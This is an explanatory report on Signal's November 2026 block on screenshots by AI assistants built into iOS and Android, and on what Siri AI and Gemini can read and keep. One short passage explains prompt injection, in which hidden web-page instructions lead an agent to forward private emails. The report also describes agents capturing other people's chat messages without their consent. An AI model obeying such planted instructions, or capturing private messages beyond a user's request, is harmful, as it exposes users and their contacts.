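# Signal's November 2026 screenshot block against AI agents on Android and iOS

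## Signal, encryption and assistants that read the screen

In November 2026 Signal announced that it would restrict screenshots on phones to stop AI assistants built into Android and iOS from capturing its users' chats. Signal is a free app for text messages, voice calls and video calls. It runs on phones and desktop computers, but desktop users must first register with an Android or iOS phone. About 70 million people used it each month as of January 2025.

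The Signal Technology Foundation, an American nonprofit, owns the company that develops the app. Moxie Marlinspike, Signal's founder, and Brian Acton, a co-founder of WhatsApp, set up the foundation in 2018 with $50 million of Acton's money. In 2024 it took in $29.4 million and spent $38.0 million, a tiny fraction of what Apple and Google, whose operating systems its phone apps run on, take in and spend. Its president, Meredith Whittaker, had long been a critic of the AI industry when she wrote the November announcement. She worked at Google for over a decade, helped organise a staff walkout there and co-founded the AI Now Institute, a policy research group.

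Signal publishes its source code, the human-readable text of its programs, so outsiders can check what the app does. It also keeps very little data about its users. According to *How to: Use Signal*, a guide from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Signal has certified to courts that the only account information it holds that police could obtain is when the user created the account and the date it last connected. AFP's *What is Signal and is it secure?* (2025) reported that security professionals rate the app among the most secure in the world. That reputation rests on end-to-end encryption, which only the devices of the people in a conversation can undo, so no server in between can read the messages.

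### The path of a message

Suppose one person writes to another to arrange a meeting. In outline, the message travels like this:

1. The sender types the words. The keyboard passes each letter to Signal, and the operating system (the basic software that runs the phone) draws it on the screen. So far the message is ordinary text.
2. If the two phones have never exchanged messages, the sender's app fetches the recipient's public keys from Signal's server. A public key is a long number that its owner can give to anyone, while a matching private key stays on the owner's phone. From the recipient's public keys and its own private ones, the sender's app computes a secret number. The recipient's app can compute the same number from the opposite halves. Someone who holds only the public keys cannot feasibly do so.
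3. The sender's app derives from that secret a fresh key for this one message and scrambles the text with it.
4. The scrambled text goes to Signal's server, which stores it until the recipient's phone connects. The server has no key.
5. The recipient's app downloads the scrambled text, derives the same message key and recovers the words.
6. The app saves the words in its database on the phone. If the recipient's settings allow previews, it also passes them to the operating system to show as a notification.
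7. The recipient opens the chat, and the operating system draws the words on the screen.

The message is encrypted from the end of step 3 until step 5. Before and after that, it is plain text so that people can read it. Software that reads the screen at step 1 or step 7 can therefore obtain the message without a key and without exploiting a flaw in the encryption.

Messages also appear on any computer that either person has linked to their account and, in a group, on every member's phone, which may be more devices than the participants have in mind. The sender controls only one or a few of these devices, and the sender's settings don't stop an assistant on someone else's phone from copying the chat.

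Encryption has never stopped a recipient from photographing the screen or showing the phone to a friend, but in those cases a person decides to share a particular message. An assistant might copy a message while carrying out a task, without anyone in the conversation having thought about that message.

Whittaker gave an example of such an errand in June 2026. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, had predicted that users would let the company's Copilot assistant do their Christmas shopping by following family group chats to learn who wanted what. Whittaker said Copilot would need a credit card, a browser, Signal, a home address, a calendar and the ability to message siblings on the user's behalf. Whittaker said this would be "a kind of a backdoor" for Signal, in a Bloomberg interview quoted in The Next Web's *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'* (2026).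 A backdoor is normally a deliberate weakness in a security system that lets someone around it, often without the user's knowledge. Whittaker's use of the word is looser, since the encryption is untouched and the user has asked for the help. But the other people in the family chat have not asked for it, and the effect on them is much the same because software outside the conversation has the text.

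### How well the encryption holds up

None of this would matter much if Signal's encryption were itself easy to break. The evidence is that it is not.

Step 2 had a known weakness, because a dishonest server could hand out a false public key and so place an eavesdropper between two users. Users could rule this out by comparing a "safety number" on their two phones, ideally in person, but almost nobody did, according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit who Signal says you are talking to*. In August 2026 Signal automated the check. It now keeps a tamper-evident ledger of registrations and account changes, independent auditors sign each entry, and each user's app periodically checks that user's identifiers against the ledger.

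Stronger evidence came from Google, the maker of Android, on 10 November 2026, ten days before Signal's announcement. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) described a formal verification of libsignal, the code library that carries out Signal's encryption. Formal verification means stating a security property as a mathematical proposition and proving that the program always satisfies it, whereas testing can only show that the program behaved well in the cases tried.

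Researchers had analysed Signal's cryptography this way before. *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* (Bhargavan, 2025) describes how the company Cryspen worked with Signal on protections against future quantum computers, from design to code. *Automated formal analysis of Signal's Double Ratchet* (Cheval, Jacomme and Richards, 2026) covers every feature of the procedure Signal uses to keep changing its keys, and reports attacks and fixes along with proofs. Google's researchers worked at a lower level, on the machine code that a processor executes. A programmer's mistake can still make a sound design fail there.

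Their system, AlphaProof Code, used AI agents to help write the propositions, and people reviewed every one. Other agents then wrote the proofs in Lean, a language whose checker accepts a proof only if each step follows. The result ran to about 6.5 million lines and took four weeks. Two of the properties explain a good deal about how Signal works:

- **Forward secrecy** protects old messages if a key leaks later. Signal's apps keep replacing their keys, feeding each secret into a function that is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse, so a thief with today's key cannot work back to yesterday's.
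- **Post-compromise security** restores protection after a break-in. As the two phones exchange messages they mix new secrets into their keys, and a thief who has lost access to the phone can no longer follow.

The researchers also put two long-fixed Signal bugs back into a copy of the code. The system proved the altered versions insecure, which is some assurance that it does not approve whatever it receives. The security expert Bruce Schneier thought the work "seems like a good thing". A reader commenting under Schneier (2026), *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, asked who would read six million lines. Lean checks the proof, so people don't have to read it, but they must trust about 26,000 lines that define the security properties and model how the processor behaves.

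The proof has gaps. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the researchers checked a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not all of libsignal. VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) lists what they left out, including group chats, the Android and iOS apps themselves, key generation, use across several devices, and leaks through channels such as timing or power use. Group chats are a serious omission for ordinary users. But closing all these gaps would not stop an assistant that reads the screen, because it exploits none of them.

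Encryption still protects messages from anyone who taps the network or seizes the server, so another comment under Schneier's post went too far in saying, "If you don't have end-point security, you've got worse than nothing." The first commenter more usefully suggested encrypting and decrypting messages on a device separate from the one that connects to the network. This would work in principle, because the phone would carry only encrypted text, which an assistant on it could not read. But the commenter expected hardly anyone to accept the inconvenience, and the approach is impractical for a messenger with 70 million users.

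### What an app leaves to the operating system

Signal therefore has to rely on the phone's existing operating system to display messages. The app supplies text, pictures and their positions, and the operating system combines them with what other visible apps supply into one image for the display. A screenshot is a copy of that image.

Apps also give the operating system a structured description of their windows, which identifies each element and its text, such as a paragraph and its words or a button labeled "Send". Screen readers, which read the screen aloud for blind people, depend on this description. Software can use it if the user grants the accessibility permission, which is meant for assistive tools and allows software to read and operate other apps.

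Notifications work similarly. Signal passes the sender's name and the message to the operating system, which displays them, perhaps on a locked screen, while Signal is closed.

Files are somewhat better protected. Android and iOS give each app a private storage area and keep other apps out of it. The operating system enforces this separation, which protects apps from each other but not from the system itself. Signal can encrypt its database, which helps against a thief who copies the files. But the app needs the key whenever it opens the database, and the operating system also manages the storage where that key is kept.

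Whittaker (2026), in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, calls Android, Apple's systems and Windows "the oceans in which Signal, and other applications, must swim". Whittaker is arguing a case, but the description is technically fair. Signal has a version for Linux, which Google, Apple and Microsoft don't control, but even a Linux user needs a phone to register. This dependence was mostly a theoretical worry when operating systems only displayed messages. Once the maker of an operating system adds an assistant that answers questions about the screen, the system can also make use of what the messages mean.

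### Two kinds of agent and four ways to a message

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks for a user, often across several apps, rather than only answering questions. Phones can have two kinds of agent. An operating-system agent, such as Apple's Siri AI or, on Android, Google's Gemini, is built into the operating system and can read content and act for the user. A third-party agent, such as Meta's Muse, is an app that the user installs, and it reaches other apps through permissions that the user grants.

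Third-party agents and operating-system agents differ in who can refuse them access. A third-party agent needs the user's permission to reach into other apps. Whittaker complains that the makers of such agents encourage people to grant deep permissions during setup, and that accessibility settings then serve as a "skeleton key". Even so, the user can withdraw the permission later, and the operating system enforces that choice. With an operating-system agent, one company writes the assistant, decides what it can reach and decides how users and other developers can refuse it. The same assistant can be either kind, depending on the device. Gemini is part of the system on many Android phones and an ordinary app on an iPhone.

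Either kind of agent could obtain a Signal message in four ways. One is to take an image of the screen and recognise the words in it, which captures whatever is visible at that moment, including photographs. Another is to extract the text from the structured description of the screen, which gives the exact wording without an image. A defence against screenshots does not necessarily block this second method.

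The other two ways do not require the chat to be open. Notifications show new messages as they arrive, unless the user has set Signal to hide names and content. Stored files could expose the most, possibly years of conversation, but they are the hardest to reach. The exceptions are photos and documents that the user has saved from Signal to the phone's shared storage, which other apps may have permission to read.

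On 20 November 2026, Signal said it was preventing screenshots in its app on iOS 27, and on Android whenever it detects an AI assistant trying to read the screen. Users can turn the block off, and Whittaker calls it incomplete.

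## Signal's own account of what it did and why

### What changed on iPhones, Android phones and Macs

News reports tended to treat the iPhone and Android measures as one. *Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems to protect data* (Smalley, 2026) reported that Signal would block screenshots by default on both companies' systems. The headline of *Signal now blocks screenshots by default to stymie AI agents* (Shanklin, 2026) gives the same impression. In fact, Signal blocks screenshots by default on iPhones but not on Android.

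On an iPhone with iOS 27, a new setting called Block Siri AI is on by default. Until the phone's owner turns it off, nobody can take a screenshot inside Signal, including the owner. Pogorelec tried to take one and got a picture of the Signal logo on a white background (*Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages*, 2026).

On Android, screenshots in Signal work as before until the app detects an AI assistant trying to read the screen. The app then turns on its Screen security setting, which blocks all screenshots, and shows a prompt that lets the user turn the setting off.

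Signal waits for an assistant before it blocks screenshots because it didn't want to confuse users, according to *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (anoni.net community, 2026), which paraphrases a footnote to Signal's announcement. On many manufacturers' versions of Android, though not on Google's Pixel phones, an app that has disabled screenshots cannot reliably tell when the user tries to take one. The user would press the buttons, get no screenshot and see no explanation.

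The block is automatic on iPhones, but on Android Whittaker promises it only for "Android versions where we can detect an AI assistant", without listing them. Android users who don't want to depend on detection can turn on Screen security by hand.

Signal does not block screenshots on Macs because, it explains in another footnote, it found no API (a set of functions through which one program can use another) that reliably stops them there. macOS lets an app guard against continuous screen recording, but Signal says most agents take single screenshots. Signal advises people with macOS 27 to add the app to Excluded Apps, an Apple setting that lets a user bar Siri from chosen apps.

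### Whittaker's argument

Whittaker presents the block as a repeat of what Signal did in 2025 against Recall, Microsoft's screenshot feature for Windows 11. Her case for it goes like this:

1. Apple and Google are building AI agents deep into their operating systems. Her examples are Gemini Intelligence on Android and Onscreen Awareness, Apple's name for Siri AI's ability to use what is on the screen.
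2. To answer questions and carry out tasks, these agents "scan" the screen. If a Signal chat is open, they capture it.
3. The captured content becomes available to whatever local database or remote server the agent is using at that moment. Signal has no control over it there.
4. A chat contains other people's messages, so a capture on one phone exposes everyone in the conversation.
5. Signal can therefore no longer guarantee privacy by itself, even though its code is open and its encryption has held up.

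Most of the uncertainty is in step 3. A database on the phone and a company's server carry quite different risks. A thief or a malicious program would have to get into the phone to read the database, while the company, hackers or a court might be able to get a copy from the server. Whittaker doesn't say which agent uses which, how long either keeps the content, or who can read it. She objects that the maker of the operating system decides where the data goes and Signal has no say. Her complaint isn't that the destination is random, although Smalley's report has her warning that the data goes to databases and servers "at random".

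Step 5 depends on Whittaker's use of the word "independently" to describe Signal's guarantee. Strictly speaking, that guarantee was never independent, because Signal has always relied on the operating system to display messages. Her complaint is fairer as a complaint about how Apple and Google have begun to use their control of the operating system.

Whittaker also does not address consent or separate captures that a user requests from captures that the system makes unprompted. A person who asks Siri to explain a message in a Signal chat wants Siri to read it. Meta defends the AI features in its own messaging apps in a similar way. It told Fortune that they work only when users choose to use them, and that its assistant can't read a message unless someone sends it to the assistant (Nolan, 2025, *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging*).

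Step 4 is a partial reply, since the friend who wrote the message never agreed to have it captured. But people can also copy a friend's message into a chatbot without the friend's agreement, and no screenshot setting prevents that. The argument is strongest against capture that nobody in the conversation asked for. Whittaker doesn't say how much of that takes place.

### What she means by an existential threat

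Near the beginning, Whittaker describes an "existential threat" to Signal and its ability to carry out its mission. At the end, she uses the same phrase for the threat to "privacy at the application layer", meaning privacy in the apps that run on top of an operating system, and to independent developers.

Whittaker uses the phrase in a much narrower sense than human extinction, which it often refers to in debates about AI. A year earlier, at the Slush technology conference in Helsinki, she told Nolan that an agent would need access to a user's Signal contacts and messages, and that such access "really nullifies our reason for being". People choose Signal because it keeps their messages private. If the phone passes those messages to other software, they have little reason to prefer Signal to a messenger with more features.

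She told Nolan that the threat extends to anyone who builds apps for phones or computers. In the November post she calls Signal "the canary in the coal mine". The comparison is reasonable up to a point, because a bank or a clinic also puts sensitive text on the screen and depends on the operating system to display it. But Signal promises more than most apps do, so it has more to lose.

Taken literally, though, the phrase overstates what Whittaker describes. She reports no loss of users and no plan to close, and in the same post she announces a measure that stops screenshots on current iPhones.

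Signal's weak bargaining position makes a better case for the word. In June 2026 Whittaker explained in a Bloomberg interview why Signal would rather leave a market than weaken its encryption, according to the episode description for *AI Wants Your Life* on The Mishal Husain Show. Signal can credibly threaten a government this way because it could withdraw from one country and carry on elsewhere. It can't make the same threat to Apple and Google, because every Signal account requires a phone and leaving both Android and iOS would end the service. If the two companies settled on a design that Signal found unacceptable, Signal would have to put up with it or shut down.

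### How the argument developed

Whittaker had been making parts of this case for at least a year, but in the Nolan interview she talked mainly about attackers. An agent that can book, buy and reply for its user needs bank details, passwords and messages, and anyone who takes control of the agent can use all of them.

Nolan explains prompt injection, one way to take control of an agent. An attacker hides instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page during another task follows them as if they came from its user. It might then forward private emails or open a fraudulent site.

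Whittaker called the way companies were adding agents to operating systems "very reckless". She said that companies have spent so much on AI infrastructure that they must keep impressing investors every quarter, and that they therefore release products without proper review by their security teams. Nolan's article gives no example of a product that skipped such a review.

She also dismissed the benefits, saying, "No one wants AI in their messaging app." This is an exaggeration. Nolan reports that consumers are divided and that some are interested in translation and summaries. A block on screen reading is a loss for those people.

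Tiwari and Whittaker make the more theoretical part of the case in the abstract of their talk *AI Agent, AI Spy*. They describe the operating system as having once been a "relatively neutral" manager of resources. It divided memory, storage and the screen among apps and did not use what the apps displayed. They argue that agents turn it into something that pursues goals, and that the companies that build it, rather than users or app developers, ultimately control it.

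Whittaker wants to defend this line between app and operating system. Phones normally keep chats, calendars and payment cards in separate apps, and an agent like the Christmas-shopping assistant is useful because it combines their data. When Whittaker called such an agent a kind of backdoor in June 2026, she was objecting to this combining of data, not to a flaw in any one app.

The conflict is partly unavoidable, because an assistant that works across every app on a phone cannot also leave every app's data alone. But its maker can choose which apps to exempt, and Signal is asking makers to do so.

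Until recently, Whittaker described this as something still to come. WIRED's *The Age of the All-Access AI Agent Is Here* quotes her as saying that agents' "total infiltration" of the operating system "is not here yet", but that companies were pushing for it and gave developers no way to opt out. In November 2026, she wrote that agents were already capturing Signal data. Apple's release of Siri AI in September and Signal's own investigation could explain the change.

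### An investigation without published findings

Whittaker writes that Signal's developers spent considerable time over several months on "forensic investigations across Android and iOS" to learn what happens when an AI system accesses an app's data, because Apple and Google document it so poorly. These investigations are the most direct evidence Signal could have for its claims, but Signal has not published the findings, as Bot Mutiny's *Signal Restricts Screenshots on iOS 27 and Android* (2026) pointed out four days after the announcement. Bot Mutiny also found no independent test of what Apple's or Google's agents store from Signal chats.

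Signal hasn't described its method either. An investigator could send a distinctive phrase in a test chat, ask the assistant a question about the screen, and then search the phone's storage for the phrase. Finding it outside Signal's own files would show that something had kept a copy. The investigator could also record when the phone sent data to Apple or Google, and how much. Finding out what that data contained would be far harder because it is normally encrypted, and an outsider can't examine what a company does with it on its servers. So Signal may know a good deal about copies on the phone but still have to guess what data leaves it and what happens to that data afterward.

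In her opening lines, Whittaker says Signal is stopping agents from "potentially capturing and storing" data, but she later writes that "your sensitive data is being captured, stored, and made accessible" to databases and servers. The first claim is enough to justify the block, because a privacy app can reasonably guard against a kind of data capture before it has happened. The second is a claim about how Siri AI and Gemini behave now, and Signal would need to release its findings to support it.

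Her other claims also divide into what happens now and what might:

- **Happening now, in her account:** agents in the operating system scan the screen and capture Signal content. Third-party agents "in many cases" use accessibility settings to get at app data.
- **Possible, in her account:** agents might retrieve content that is already in the phone's files, which the block would not prevent. A user who turns the block off "will potentially expose" messages to agents, including messages from contacts.

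She does not allege that anyone at Apple or Google has read a Signal message, or that a particular user has come to harm.

Signal has some credibility on its claims about what is happening now, because it wrote the app and is better placed than most outsiders to see when other software reads from it. It also blocked screenshots by default for iPhone users, even though many people take screenshots of chats for harmless reasons, such as saving an address or a joke. Its willingness to inconvenience them suggests that it believes what it says, but it could still be wrong about what the agents store.

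However, Signal has an interest in the outcome. Ten days before the announcement, Parker (2026) explained in *Proudly nonprofit*, a post about Signal's in-app fundraising messages, that its public funding comes primarily from user donations. Its donors presumably care about privacy, and a warning about Apple and Google may well encourage them to give. Signal was also in talks with both companies when it published the warning, and public pressure could help it in those talks. None of this makes the account false. Signal's description of its own app deserves to be taken more or less at face value, while its description of what happens inside Siri AI and Gemini is an informed allegation.

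### The two demands

Whittaker addresses two demands to Apple, Google and Microsoft:

1. Developers should have an easy and well-documented way to opt an app out of AI data access and processing. It should cover screen reading, access to files, notifications, APIs and other operating-system frameworks (ready-made components that apps use), and she says the list isn't complete. Opting out must not undermine what the app is for.
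2. The companies should publish better documentation and technical specifications of how their agents work, above all how they access and process data.

The first demand ends with a condition because Signal currently can't stop an assistant from taking a screenshot without stopping the user too. Notifications pose a similar problem. Signal could leave the text out of all of them, but then people would have to open the app to find out whether a message was urgent. Whittaker calls these "drastic compromises to the core user experience".

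Smalley describes the first demand as an opt-out for users, but Whittaker asks for one that developers control. Apple already gives users an opt-out through Excluded Apps, and Whittaker thanks the allies who pushed for such changes. But every user has to find that setting, and in a group of twenty, one member who hasn't could expose what the other nineteen write. A developer opt-out would let Signal cover all of its users on a given system at once.

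A fair objection is that a developer's opt-out could overrule the phone's owner, who may want an assistant to translate messages or read them aloud. A company might also use privacy as a pretext for shutting out a rival's assistant. Signal's own block suggests a compromise, because Signal sets the default and the user can change it. Whittaker doesn't say whether she wants the operating-system version to work the same way.

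The demand for documentation is more modest and would probably cost the companies less. Documentation would also make Signal's claims easier to check. If Apple stated exactly when Siri AI reads the screen and how long it keeps the text, a researcher could test a phone against that statement. Whittaker adds that confidential computing, which processes data on servers inside protected hardware, does not fully solve the problem because the provider still decides how much privacy to guarantee.

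Whittaker's own proposal has the same problem, because Apple and Google would each enforce the opt-out from their own assistant. Signal would have each company's word and a specification to test it against. That would be much better than what it has now, but it would not restore the independent guarantee whose loss she complains about. The opt-out would also not cover agents that users install themselves, such as Meta's Muse. Whittaker says developers need separate tools for those.

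Despite her talk of existential threats, Whittaker is "cautiously optimistic" about the companies because some operating system makers, "like Google and Apple", are discussing with Signal how their agents should treat privacy-sensitive apps. She would like the talks to produce industry-wide standards and hopes to have more to report soon. She mentions no commitment from either company and does not name Microsoft as a participant.

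## What Apple's and Google's documents say their assistants can read

Whittaker did not say which assistant keeps a captured message, where it keeps it or for how long. Apple and Google answer part of this in their documents, Apple more fully. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) reviewed both companies' documentation for a guide it wrote before Apple released Siri AI, but could not always find out how they store data, who has access to it or what they may use it for.

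In their announcements, help pages and privacy terms, Apple and Google describe how their assistants are designed and make promises about them. The promises are some evidence of how the assistants behave, since a company that breaks its published privacy terms risks fines and lawsuits. But only a test on a phone can show what Siri or Gemini does when someone opens it over a Signal chat.

### What Siri AI reads

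Apple (2026) announced Siri AI on 8 June as an entirely new version of its assistant. In Apple's example of Onscreen Awareness, the feature Whittaker singles out, a user gets a text about a potluck, discusses with Siri what to bring and then adds a recipe to the Notes app. In Apple's September launch text, which appears in MacDailyNews' *Apple's Siri AI, a profoundly more capable and personal assistant* (2026), someone looking at a sports team's website asks Siri to add the upcoming home games to the calendar.

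Both examples begin with a request. iPhone users call up Siri by saying "Hey Siri", pressing the side button or swiping down from the top of the screen. Apple's June announcement gives no example of Onscreen Awareness reading the screen unprompted.

However, people can open Siri unintentionally. Klosowski (2026), in *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access*, explains that Siri AI merges Siri with Spotlight, the iPhone's search tool. A user who pulls down on the screen to look for an app now also opens Siri. Apple does not specify in the announcement or its privacy terms whether Siri examines the screen as soon as it opens or only when a question requires it. This determines whether Siri reads an open Signal chat when the user searches for another app.

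According to the Apple news site MacRumors, Siri can read the text on the screen, analyse images and work out where a photo was taken if something in it is recognisable. A related Apple feature, Visual Intelligence, lets users ask questions about what they are looking at, and on iPads it is part of the screenshot tool. Apple's announcement does not specify whether an ordinary question to Siri involves a screenshot, the structured description of the screen, or both.

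Siri now proofreads automatically as people type, and Apple says it does so in most third-party apps. Proofreading requires the draft's text, not a picture of the screen, so a screenshot block might not stop it. Apple doesn't list the apps in its announcement or say whether all the proofreading happens on the phone.

Siri can also search a user's stored information. In another of Apple's launch examples, a user asks what a relative suggested doing during a visit. Siri finds a message about baking a family recipe, gets the instructions from an old email and adds the ingredients to a shopping list. By default, Siri searches Apple's own apps, such as Notes and Messages, according to EFF's *Hey Siri, How Do I Limit AI Data Access?* (2026). It can search other companies' apps only if their developers connect them to Spotlight's index, so it can't search stored Signal chats this way unless Signal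 supplies them.

Apple already lets developers decide whether their apps' content goes into the index, which makes Whittaker's demand for a developer opt-out look less radical. She wants developers to have a similar choice about on-screen content.

Siri Suggestions propose shortcuts and search results based on how a person uses the phone. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* terms, dated 26 October 2026, list emails, messages, images, contacts and notifications among the data Suggestions may use. The user does not have to request this. A Signal notification that displays a message seems to fall within those terms. Apple says the processing takes place on the phone and that it does not store Suggestions on its servers.

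### Where Siri sends the text and what Apple keeps

Siri AI runs partly on the phone and partly on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers for AI requests that need more computing power. The search index stays on the device.

Apple gives two slightly different accounts of how requests are divided between the iPhone and its servers. The *iPhone User Guide* says the phone first checks whether it can handle a request and sends only the more complex ones to the servers. According to Apple's privacy terms, the servers may analyse a request to decide how best to answer it, including whether the phone can do so. Under those terms, a request can reach Apple even if the phone ends up answering it.

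Apple promises that the servers process only data relevant to the request. This limits what they process when the user asks about one address in a chat, but hardly at all when the user asks, "What should I reply?", because the whole visible conversation is relevant.

The servers probably do much of the processing. *Apple ships Siri AI today but not in the EU or China* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Apple sets undisclosed daily caps on requests to them and plans to sell expanded access later. Apple would have little reason to cap these requests if people rarely made them.

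What Apple keeps depends on the kind of data:

| Data | Where it stays | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Content that Private Cloud Compute processes | Apple's protected servers | Until the servers return the result |
| Searches, including those made through Siri | Apple, unless the user turns off Help Apple Improve Search | No period in the Siri privacy terms |
| Type of request, whether it succeeded, device details and, if the user allows it, approximate location | Apple, under a changing random identifier | Up to two years |
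| Conversations in the Siri app | The user's devices, which sync them through iCloud with end-to-end encryption | 30 days, one year or forever, as the user chooses |
| Audio, text and Siri app history of people who opt in to improving Siri | Apple, under a changing random identifier | No period in the Siri privacy terms |

The choice of periods for conversations comes from Engadget's *How to use the new Siri app in iOS 27*, which describes a test version. The rest comes from Apple's privacy terms and user guide.

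If these documents are accurate, text from a Signal chat is most likely to survive in the user's own Siri history. If Siri summarised a chat and the summary went into that history, Signal could not delete it, even if the user had set the original messages to delete themselves after a chosen time. iOS 27.2, which Apple released on 26 October, lets Siri recall what it told the user in earlier conversations, according to MacRumors' *Apple Announces When iOS 27 and Revamped 'Siri AI' Will Be Released* (2026).

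Searches can also leak information from a chat, but less of it. If a friend recommends a restaurant in a chat and the user asks Siri when it opens, Apple may store the restaurant's name as part of a search. Apple says it does not associate Siri data with the user's Apple Account. The name of a clinic or a lawyer might be more sensitive than a restaurant's.

Whittaker's warning about "databases" and "servers" fits Siri AI's design, in which content can go to both. Her word "stored" fits less well, because Apple says that the servers keep no content after answering and that the lasting copies of conversations are on devices the user controls.

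Anyone with a supported iPhone can check a small part of this. The phone can export a list of requests it sent to Private Cloud Compute over the last 15 minutes or seven days, under Settings > Privacy & Security > Apple Intelligence Report. A researcher could ask Siri about a test message in Signal and then look for that request in the report. Apple's own software writes the report, so it would be better evidence of what left the phone than of what didn't.

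An older case shows why such checks are worth making. EFF recounts that when people dictated WhatsApp messages to Siri, the text also went to Apple's servers, along with details such as the recipient's phone number. Researchers confirmed that the text was sent there, and Apple replied that this was expected behaviour. Its privacy policy had allowed for it all along, but a WhatsApp user who knew only that the app was end-to-end encrypted would not have guessed that Apple received the text.

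### Who can use Siri AI

iOS 27 runs on iPhones as old as the iPhone 11 from 2019, but Siri AI requires an iPhone 15 Pro, an iPhone 15 Pro Max or a model from the iPhone 16 generation onward. It also runs on iPads and Macs with an M1 chip or later, and on a few other Apple devices. Apple's terms describe Siri AI as opt-in, and people who leave it off do not send their Siri requests to Private Cloud Compute.

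Apple released its assistant in English only on 14 September as a beta, an unfinished version for public use (Apple, 2026). It promised French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish for October and announced additional languages on 26 October, less than four weeks before Signal's block.

Apple said in June that it would offer Siri AI in the European Union on Macs and the Vision Pro headset but not, at first, on iPhones, iPads or watches. It said it would not offer Siri AI in China on any device until it had worked through regulatory requirements. Rijo reports that the EU and China were still excluded from the launch on 14 September, though the headline does not mention the exception for Macs and headsets.

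The two exclusions have different causes. Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, a European law that requires the largest platforms to open up to competitors, in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026). It says EU regulators rejected all its proposals for introducing Siri AI while "safely supporting other virtual assistants". This is Apple's side of a dispute with its regulator, but a rule that gives rival assistants the same access as Siri could make things harder for Signal by increasing the number of companies whose software reads the screen.

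Nor does the delay fully protect Europeans, because they may share Signal groups with people elsewhere who have Siri AI.

### What Gemini reads and keeps

Google has comparable features on Android. *Signal blocks AI assistants from snooping on your encrypted messages* (Cluley, 2026) pairs Apple's Onscreen Awareness with Google's Gemini Intelligence, which can answer questions and carry out tasks for the user. Its screen context feature, which matters most for an open chat, lets Gemini use the text or an image of the current screen. Google calls this feature "Intelligent Screen Context", according to *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* (Klosowski, 2026).

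A user who asks Gemini to turn a plan in a chat into a calendar event knows roughly what Gemini will read. On a longer task, like the Christmas shopping in Whittaker's example, the agent may choose which screens to read, so the user's permission is much vaguer than permission to read a particular message. The same is true of Siri AI as it gains more actions in other apps.

Besides reading the screen, Gemini can connect to individual apps. On Android, people can link it to WhatsApp and have it write and send messages there. Signal does not offer a connection to Gemini.

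Notifications are a way around that. EFF's guide states that Gemini cannot read them by default, but users can grant it access through Utilities, the part of Gemini that helps operate the device. Utilities can then read, summarise and reply to notifications, including Signal's. EFF found nothing in Google's documentation on what Utilities collects, stores or sends to Google. When EFF asked, Google replied that it builds technical protections, uses data responsibly and gives people tools to control Gemini. EFF concluded that no technical barrier prevents Google from getting the text of notifications. That conclusion goes slightly further than Google's reply supports, though Google did not rule it out when it easily could have.

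Google's handling of Gemini conversations looks clearly worse for privacy than Apple's handling of Siri conversations. EFF writes that, by default, Google saves what people do in Gemini in a history called Gemini Apps Activity, keeps it indefinitely, lets human reviewers see it and uses it to train its products. If the user turns the history off, Google still keeps conversations for 72 hours. Google says it does not review those conversations or use them to improve its AI, but EFF regards this as a policy that no technical barrier enforces.

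These details are older than Gemini's current screen features, and Google may have changed them. EFF was also describing messages that people wrote with Gemini, and Google could handle captured screens differently. But if Google treats a question about the screen like any other Gemini conversation, Whittaker's claim that agents capture and store Signal content fairly describes Gemini. The claim would then be better supported for Google than for Apple, although she makes it about agents in general.

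### What users can turn off

Apple has renamed its Siri controls several times, which is partly why guides disagree. EFF's older guide describes a switch called "Use with Siri Requests" in each app's settings. For the first version of iOS 27, *Siri's Access To Your Personal Data Is Greater Than Ever* (Adorno, 2026) gives the path as Settings > Siri > App Access, where the user picks an app and turns off "Learn from this App".

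iOS 27.2 then added Excluded Apps, under Settings > Siri > Excluded Apps. Kasiya (2026), in *You Can Now Choose Which Apps Siri AI Can Access*, describes it as a way to block the assistant from an app's data. It fulfilled a request from EFF, which had wanted a simple way to keep the operating system's AI out of an app, even at the cost of some features. Klosowski (2026), in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI*, had found the launch version's controls "pretty confusing".

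By Apple's privacy terms, adding an app to the list has these effects:

- Siri stops using information from the app to personalise its answers.
- Siri stops taking actions in the app.
- Siri stops using the app's data for suggestions in other apps.

Excluding an app also stops Onscreen Awareness in that app, but the terms don't mention this. It is the most important effect for a Signal user, so Apple ought to put it in writing. Signal evidently has some confidence in the setting, because it recommends excluding the app to Mac users, and it can't protect them by blocking screenshots.

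Unlike Signal's own Block Siri AI setting, Excluded Apps restricts only Siri and still allows screenshots. Someone with iOS 27.2 could exclude Signal, turn off Signal's block and take screenshots again.

People who want none of this can choose Turn Off Siri in Siri's settings. EFF's older guide said Siri had no universal off switch, but that is now out of date.

Android users have several partial controls. EFF's guide gives these:

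- **History:** in the Gemini app, tap the profile picture, open Gemini Apps Activity and turn it off. Google will still keep conversations for 72 hours.
- **Connected apps:** tap the profile picture, open Apps and turn off any app that Gemini should not reach.
- **Notifications:** in the phone's own settings, withdraw the Google app's access to notifications.
- **The app itself:** delete Gemini, which only some phone models allow, and go back to the older Google Assistant.

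Turning off an app in the list of connected apps disconnects it from Gemini but does not stop Gemini from reading that app's window through screen context. In late November 2026, screen context reportedly had no control for individual apps, so Android users had no equivalent of Excluded Apps. They would be safer turning on Signal's Screen security by hand than relying on detection.

### The dispute over confidential computing

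Apple's main answer to worries about its servers is that it can't read what they process. This is a form of confidential computing. The protected hardware is often called a trusted execution environment, or TEE. Apple's user guide describes roughly the following process for Private Cloud Compute:

1. The iPhone decides that a request needs a larger model than it can run.
2. Before sending anything, it makes the servers prove their identity and configuration. Engineers call this attestation.
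3. The iPhone sends the data relevant to the request.
4. The servers run only software that Apple has signed and verified, and the Secure Enclave, an isolated part of Apple's main chip, guards their encryption keys.
5. The servers return the answer and remove the data.

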